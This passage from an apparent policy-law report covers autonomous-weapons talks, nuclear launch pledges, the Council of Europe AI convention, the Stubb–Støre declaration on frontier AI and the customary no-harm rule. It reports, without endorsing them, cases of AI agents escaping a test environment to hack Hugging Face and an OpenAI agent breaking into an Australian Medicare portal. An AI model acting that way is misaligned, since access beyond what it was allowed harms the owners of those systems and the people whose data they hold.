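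Both sides would probably agree that the attack on the town is unlawful under existing rules, but they disagree about what the commander must do beforehand. Supporters of a protocol want all armies to have the same duties to test such weapons and restrict where they operate. Opponents would leave this to each army. The supporters have the better argument, because a commander who does not know the weapon's error rate cannot judge whether an attack would be lawful in the valley or the town. The September text still requires users to be able to understand a weapon's expected effects, but the references to reliability and predictability would have made that duty more precise.

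The ICRC wants any binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house may become a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, which would be harder for software to determine.

Specific rules would still be difficult to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval to strike can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the requirement. States could count missile silos by satellite and distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 with a neutron detector, but no comparable instrument shows whether a person approved a strike. A protocol would have to rely on military training, national courts and investigations after an attack, as most of the laws of war do.

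### The review conference of November 2026

Many states supported some kind of action, but their number did not grow. In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Russia and India among the opponents and China among those abstaining. Votes in favour fell to 161 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and to 156 in November 2025.

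The resolutions became more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) notes that the 2025 text asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the full Assembly adopted it that December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. According to an ICRC statement in Anews, 163 states in the First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument in October 2026.

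Fewer governments had committed to negotiating within the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported doing so, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged the conference to allow one year for negotiating a protocol. According to Khaama Press, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument.

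The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

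The positions of France and China are less clear. Antena 3 counts France among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but in September France had said that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. The same report describes China as supporting a new protocol, or at least open to one. In 2021 China had called for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons that would have let it continue developing them.

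The parties reached agreement on 21 November. The mandate refers to developing an instrument because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. During 2027 and 2028, the experts are to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a protocol.

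The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now produce an instrument and address its legal status by a fixed date. But one government can still block both the text and the recommendation. The parties cannot blame the result on a lack of preparation, since they had an agreed text to start from and most of them wanted to negotiate.

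### The landmine and cluster-munition route

Governments that could not get what they wanted from the CCW have twice written a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited states that wanted a complete ban to negotiate separately. They adopted one in September 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. After the CCW failed to open negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started a similar process, which produced a ban in May 2008. That ban entered into force in August 2010. Both negotiations allowed states to adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it.

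The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. More than 160 states have nevertheless joined the mine ban and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. The ban also seems to have influenced some states that did not join. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had other reasons to avoid them, including the danger to its own troops.

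That influence weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from 2023 and agreed to send it anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Governments may therefore abandon a ban when a hostile neighbour has kept the weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would face this problem from the start.

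The consensus rule can also protect a stronger treaty from a weaker one. In 2011 the United States proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About fifty states, many of them parties to the complete ban, rejected it because it would have given states a legal justification for using newer ones.

In September 2026, Panama suggested exploring an intermediate route under the CCW's own rules. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to consider a new protocol. Supporters of negotiations already have that majority, but the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt anything. The General Assembly could instead start negotiations under majority rules, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

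Even some supporters of a treaty dislike the idea of negotiating it outside the CCW. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks, and Singapore said that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that develop the weapons. Their concern is reasonable, but waiting for those states to join lets them control the timetable. A separate treaty could at least bind willing states now and stop companies in those countries from exporting prohibited weapons.

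### Political declarations on military AI

Governments have also made non-binding promises about military AI. The United States issued a political declaration in 2023 that more than fifty states have endorsed, though Russia and China have not. It calls for senior officials to oversee important military uses of AI, and for armies to test these systems and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The first version, issued in February, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version in November left this out.

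The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a document that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The American government had supported the two earlier documents, which shows that a new administration can easily drop a political commitment.

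### Who decides to launch

Few governments openly defend letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equally clear pledge.

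The 2022 promise is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the information that leaders receive. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. If an AI system had filtered the data and told him that an attack was almost certain, he would have had less reason to doubt the warning. The Lima statement would permit such a system because a human would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

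Neither pledge is a treaty. Public promises can be legally binding, as France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric tests was. But Biden and Xi expressed a shared view when they affirmed a "need", and neither expressed any intention to create a legal duty. Their statement also provides no means of verification. Inspectors would have to examine the software that carries launch orders, and no nuclear power would willingly show it to a rival that might use the knowledge to disable it.

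In 2025 the First Committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Three of these governments had already promised to keep launch decisions under human control, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected because the resolution covered not only the launch decision but the whole command system, where armed forces expect AI to be useful.

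The resolution creates no legal duty, and it is poor evidence of customary law because six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it. The pledges may still last, because leaders have their own reasons to want humans to make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Fear of a surprise attack that kills the leadership could change this. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders after such an attack, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve them.

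## The AI convention, UN resolutions and summits, 2019 to 2026

The Geneva talks cover only weapons. The first treaty on AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU). Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, but by October 2026 it had only one of the five ratifications required for it to enter into force. The worldwide agreements on civilian AI are all soft law.

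### A convention drafted in two years

In December 2021 a Council of Europe committee finished a paper on what a legal framework for AI might contain, and in 2022 a new committee began drafting a framework convention. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the negotiations were joined by the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia and several Latin American countries. China and India did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

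The negotiators could work quickly partly because they asked governments for little new. The convention requires states to apply their existing human rights duties to the design, use and retirement of AI systems, and its explanatory report says it is not meant to create new human rights. A party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so it may rely on laws it already has. The report says that administrative steps and even non-binding guidance can be enough.

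### What the parties must do

The treaty's text (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out seven principles in Articles 7 to 13: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most are very general. Under Article 12, for example, a party must take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems.

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it finds incompatible with human rights, but the treaty does not name any such use.

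Articles 14 and 15 protect people whom an AI system has harmed. Suppose Norland, the imaginary state of earlier examples, has ratified the convention, and its welfare office stops a woman's payments because an AI system flagged her for possible fraud. Norland must ensure that she can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. If a bank's AI system refuses her a loan, her protection under the convention depends on how Norland has decided to deal with private companies. If the intelligence service uses AI to watch her as a security threat, Norland does not have to apply the convention, though its other human rights treaties still bind it.

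Each party must set up or designate an independent national body to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect or penalise anyone. The review of 224 treaty studies found no link between such reporting duties and better results, although its evidence on individual fields was thin. The national bodies may matter more, because they can have legal powers that the conference lacks.

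### What the convention leaves out

Article 3 excludes national defence completely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary police work. When a government uses a system for both national security and other purposes, the convention covers only the other uses.

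The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the explanatory report. The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

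The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of these declarations. The EU will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies by implementing its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that already binds companies selling or using AI systems in the EU. Norway "shall apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors. Ukraine will "take other appropriate measures" but does not list any.

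The Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this difference to the setting in which states negotiated. Human rights treaties bind governments directly and companies only through governments. The option also made signing easier for countries without a general AI law, such as the United States. But private companies build most of the leading AI models, so the option leaves the convention weakest for the most advanced AI.

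Research is also exempt, as long as the system is not yet available for use and the testing has no potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A test that can lead to a break-in and expose private data arguably falls outside the exemption. But if the United States had been a party to the convention and had chosen "other appropriate measures", it could have met its duty by encouraging OpenAI to follow a voluntary code.

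### Four ratifications short

To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. On 23 October the Dutch register still showed no ratification other than the EU's.

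None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the last ratification needed arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

This delay also keeps out states, such as Kenya and Singapore, that are not members of the Council and took no part in the negotiations. They can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

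### Principles, resolutions and summits

The drafters borrowed from earlier soft law. They took their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies, and the explanatory report lists several other declarations they consulted. Below are the main non-binding texts and bodies, and what states are asked to do under each.

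| Text or body | What it asks of states |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (May 2019) | Promote AI that is transparent, secure and respectful of human rights, and invest in research and skills |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November 2021) | Assess the ethical effects of AI systems, and do not use them for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Identify the risks of frontier AI together and develop national safety policies |
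| General Assembly resolution proposed by the United States (March 2024) | Promote safe AI, avoid uses that violate human rights and help poorer countries to benefit |
| General Assembly resolution proposed by China (July 2024) | Help developing countries to build their own AI capacity |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (created in 2025) | No direct demands; 40 experts assess the evidence on risks and benefits in a yearly report |
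| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (created in 2025) | Meet every year to compare policies |

The General Assembly adopted both 2024 resolutions without a vote, and each superpower supported the other's text. The resolutions leave out military AI and do not call on any state to limit what it or its companies may build.

The summits began with a narrower subject, the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 emphasized development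 and access. As the agenda grew, safety took up less of it, and governments made no firmer promises about frontier models than they had in 2023.

Some people outside government wanted stronger international control of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", Gizmodo reported.

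### The Stubb–Støre declaration

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint declaration in New York on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The declaration cites recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

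The declaration makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model is deployed and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

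The first request, for mandatory testing, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. The request for shared incident reports fits the case better. A company also cannot make testing mandatory for itself, so governments would have to pass laws requiring it.

The third request attracted the most attention. The declaration does not mention the IAEA, but Støre compared the proposed institution to it, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Romanian news site DCNews reports that Stubb told Politico he personally preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20, under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the proposal,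 since these groups are smaller and more focused.

Like the IAEA, an AI institution would need its members' consent before it could verify anything. But the analogy can mislead, because nuclear inspectors can measure missing plutonium against an agreed quantity, while the declaration does not define its capability thresholds. A body that only convened states and collected incident reports would be much easier to create because it would not need a right of inspection.

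Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch. Britain did later agree, on 12 November, to cooperate on AI and its international governance with Norway, one of the declaration's initiators, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

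Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway have signed both the declaration and the Council of Europe convention, and they could do more by ratifying the convention. If all four did, it would enter into force, because with the EU they would make five parties, three of them Council of Europe member states. The convention would bind them to manage risks and to exchange relevant information about AI, including about risks that arise in research, but it would not create the institution they want.

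### The American refusal

In his speech to the General Assembly the day after the declaration, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI and announced that the United States would call the technology "super intelligence". On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

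At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he saw no reason to pause development and urged each country to legislate for its own people.

The American government is willing to control AI itself but rejects giving a foreign or international body a say over American companies. Between late May and late July 2026 it restricted the release of several frontier models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another, according to Fortune (2026). Its refusal to accept outside control resembles its insistence in 1945 on a Security Council veto over the use of its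 own troops. The refusal is a political choice, and better procedures at the UN would not change it.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States is more willing to deal with China directly. The Straits Times reports that senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November.

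These first results were procedural, and the announcement committed neither government to test its models, admit evaluators or limit development. An incident channel could still be valuable if an AI system developed in one country attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The US–Russian agreement on notifying missile launches shows that such an arrangement can survive bad relations. But an incident channel relies on each government to report honestly, and an AI incident may be much easier to conceal than a missile launch.

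China has generally been friendlier to the UN than the United States has, and wants it to be the main forum for AI governance. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. It also stresses every country's right to develop the technology and objects to American limits on chip exports. These positions appeal to many developing countries, but they do not show that China would accept inspections of its own AI companies, and China did not sign the September declaration.

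### Europe, the Global South and the Bridgetown summit

The EU has gone furthest towards binding law, by passing its AI Act and ratifying the convention. European governments are less united on creating a new institution. Germany and Spain support exploring one, but France, Italy and Poland did not sign the declaration at its launch. In the General Assembly debate, however, President Emmanuel Macron called for stronger controls, so France may object only to part of the proposal.

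Governments in the Global South also fear that wealthy countries will write rules that suit their own interests and keep the best models and chips for themselves. The Stubb–Støre declaration tries to address this concern by calling for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". That wording may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

Access to AI was again a prominent topic at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which ended on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister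 of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

The best-known demand came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres at the end of the summit. He asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted it to include every part of the world. He did not require a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. A declaration by late 2027 is possible, but a binding agreement would be much harder, since the Council of Europe needed about two years to draft a modest convention among mostly friendly states.

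### Should soft law come first?

Soft law has advantages for a technology that changes every few months. Governments can revise a guideline without ratifying an amendment, and they can try out a rule before it binds them. Soft law can also get support from both the United States and China, as it did with the Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 resolutions. It can prepare for binding law too, since the OECD's definition of an AI system went into the convention almost unchanged.

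The history of rules for cyberspace is less encouraging. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, recounts that a UN expert group on information security first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015. The General Assembly endorsed them and later opened the talks to every member. The norms are still voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. The article therefore proposes keeping most AI rules as guidance but making a few binding on states from the start, including independent testing of the largest models before release, a deadline for reporting serious incidents and advance notice of large training runs.

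This compromise makes sense because the binding rules would cover matters on which one state's silence can harm the others. But the main obstacle would remain, because the United States objects to being bound at all and can reject a short treaty as easily as a long one.

Some critics think both a treaty and more soft law would waste time. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign and research group, wants every country to license AI companies and shut out any that cannot meet basic safety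 requirements.

These critics and Kratsios all look to national law, although they want very different laws. National rules can take effect sooner than a treaty, and a market as large as the EU can make foreign companies comply if they want to sell there. A small country has much less influence. No country's laws can stop another government from developing a dangerous model for its own use, so national law cannot fully replace an agreement between the leading states.

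Two General Assembly resolutions from 1961 suggest when soft law leads to a treaty. One called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it led to the NPT because both superpowers came to want such an agreement. The other condemned the use of nuclear weapons and led only to a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. Both leading powers supported the 2024 resolutions on AI, but neither resolution called for a restriction that either power would have found burdensome.

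## Whether customary law already limits dangerous AI

The American refusal to accept international control of AI would matter less if customary law already obliged states to stop dangerous AI from harming other states. Customary rules do not require a state's signature, and a state cannot leave them by giving notice. The best candidate for such an obligation is the no-harm rule, which developed from disputes over pollution and a minefield. No international court has yet applied it to AI.

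### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. It found that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

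The *Corfu Channel* case applied a similar idea to mines rather than pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) still held Albania responsible in 1949, because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

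In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to notify Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

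The court's unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 extended the rule to the global climate, although the damage comes from the combined emissions of many states and companies. In the text published by the United Nations, the judges rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage to a neighbour. *A landmark climate verdict*, a note by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. A state might therefore be able to complain even if it is not specially injured.

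### What due diligence demands

The no-harm rule is a duty of due diligence, meaning a state must take reasonable measures to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. A state does not break the rule just because harm occurs. But the standard is objective, according to Verfassungsblog, an academic law blog, so a state cannot simply declare its own efforts sufficient.

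The ICJ expects a state to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover both public and private operators. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) points out that a state may breach its obligations merely by regulating companies inadequately. States with more money and expertise must do more. They must also look for the scientific information they need to judge a risk, so a capable government cannot use ignorance as a defence if it never investigated.

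A state must assess the risks of an activity that may cause significant harm abroad, and sometimes it must notify and consult the states in danger. A state that fails to assess the risks can break the law before anyone is hurt. In 2015 the court held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess by building a road along a border river without an assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage. The duty to assess would be the most useful part of the rule for AI, because a judgment after a catastrophe would be of little value.

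The required care grows with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. The court gave no formula for weighing the two, but one simple way is to compare average deaths per year. A chemical plant with a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people across the border would cause an average of 0.5 deaths a year. An AI project with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing ten million people abroad would cause an average of 100. The AI project would therefore call for more care, even though its accident is a thousand times less likely.

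If the true chance were 1 in 10 billion, however, the average would be only 0.001 deaths. Engineers can estimate the danger of a chemical plant from past accidents, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI, so two governments could, in good faith, choose different figures and reach opposite conclusions about what the law requires.

### Does the rule reach AI?

The no-harm rule is best established for physical damage. When the International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm in 2001, it limited them to harm through "physical consequences". If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen that spread abroad, the case would be fairly close to the established rule. A case in which an AI agent broke into foreign computers would be further from it, because the harm might not be physical.

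*Corfu Channel* could cover such break-ins, because the court did not limit its principle to physical damage. But governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it is. The United States has said it does not see enough state practice and *opinio juris* to support a general duty, and Britain has expressed similar doubts. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one that states should not knowingly allow such misuse of their territory. Its inclusion among voluntary norms suggests that some governments did not consider it binding.

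The wider reading makes sense in principle, since a state's rights do not depend on which technology someone uses to violate them. But custom depends on what states accept as law, and states have not agreed on this reading. The main doubters include a state that is home to many of the leading AI companies.

### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the premise that scientists disagree about how large this risk is but generally accept that it is not zero.

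The three lawyers then rely on the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must act before anyone can prove the danger, but they leave open what form the regulation should take.

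Druzin and colleagues' argument is weakest where it extends precaution from environmental law to AI. They cite agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and EU court rulings. But EU rulings do not show what states outside the EU accept as law, and the paper's own notes cite contrary authority. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that precaution outside environmental law "still awaits authoritative formulation". The ICJ's climate opinion treated precaution as a guide to applying other rules. Precaution is therefore probably not a customary rule in its own right outside environmental law.

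The court also made precaution part of due diligence, so a state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" fails to meet that duty. Supporters of the argument can therefore rely on the no-harm rule without a separate precautionary principle, but they would have to show that the rule covers the kind of AI harm they fear.

What precaution requires is also disputed. On a weak reading, it only permits a state to regulate and helps the state defend its rules against trade complaints. On the strongest reading, developers would have to prove a system safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers should know their products best, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way.

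The right to life has a firmer legal basis, since most states have accepted it by treaty and it is widely regarded as custom. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, holds that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities, such as a rubbish tip near homes. Experts had warned of a methane explosion at the tip two years before it happened, but no official report could describe a route to human extinction so precisely.

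*Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a case cited in the paper, also supports its argument less than it seems to. The committee considered threats to islanders from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. It found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. Druzin and colleagues could reply that there may be no such time with AI, since people might never regain control of a system once they had lost it.

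Another difficulty is that human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. This limit matters more for an accident that harms only foreigners than for extinction, which would kill a state's own people too. But neither the United States nor China lets individuals bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty the Committee oversees, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

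### Is the harm foreseeable?

Whether customary law already limits dangerous AI depends on the harm. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, a government can hardly claim that break-ins by AI agents are unforeseeable. It is much harder to establish that extinction is foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but the survey did not ask whether this was likely.

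The paper quotes the lawyer John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether it poses existential risks, so regulators should wait until they know more. The three lawyers who wrote it respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His view is a good reason for cautious policy, but it does not show that states regard caution as a legal duty.

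The climate opinion relied on decades of reports by a UN scientific panel, and the judges called the risk "indisputably established". The new UN panel on AI might eventually provide similar evidence. Until then, the case that customary law imposes a duty is much stronger for intrusions and other harms that have already occurred than for extinction.

Even if the duty exists, it may require less than campaigners hope. If the ICJ's standard applied to AI, a state could probably comply by requiring companies to test dangerous systems and report serious incidents, and by enforcing those rules. It would not have to ban or pause development. The court also held that states must try in good faith to act together on climate change but need not conclude treaties. A government with advanced AI companies and no binding safety rules for them would be the most exposed to a complaint.

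### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state can be responsible for failing to regulate a company without being responsible for what the company did. The second kind of responsibility requires attribution, meaning that the law treats the company's act as the state's own. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow this in a few situations:

- The law gives the company governmental powers, and it is using them (Article 5).
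- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges the act afterwards and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

A state is not responsible for a private group's conduct merely because it funds and regulates the group. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had armed, trained and paid the Nicaraguan rebels, but it did not attribute all the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which the abuses took place.

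The 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran shows the difference between a state's responsibility for its own acts and its responsibility for failing to prevent the acts of others. The ICJ did not treat the students' initial attack as Iran's own act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state when Iran's leaders approved it and kept it going. Similarly, a government would not become responsible for an AI company's attack merely by hosting the company, but it might if it endorsed the attack and used the stolen data.

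### The agent in the Australian health portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

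OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The notice went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and criticised the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

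No court has ruled on how international law applies to this incident. The analysis below applies the general rules to the published facts, and a court might disagree with it.

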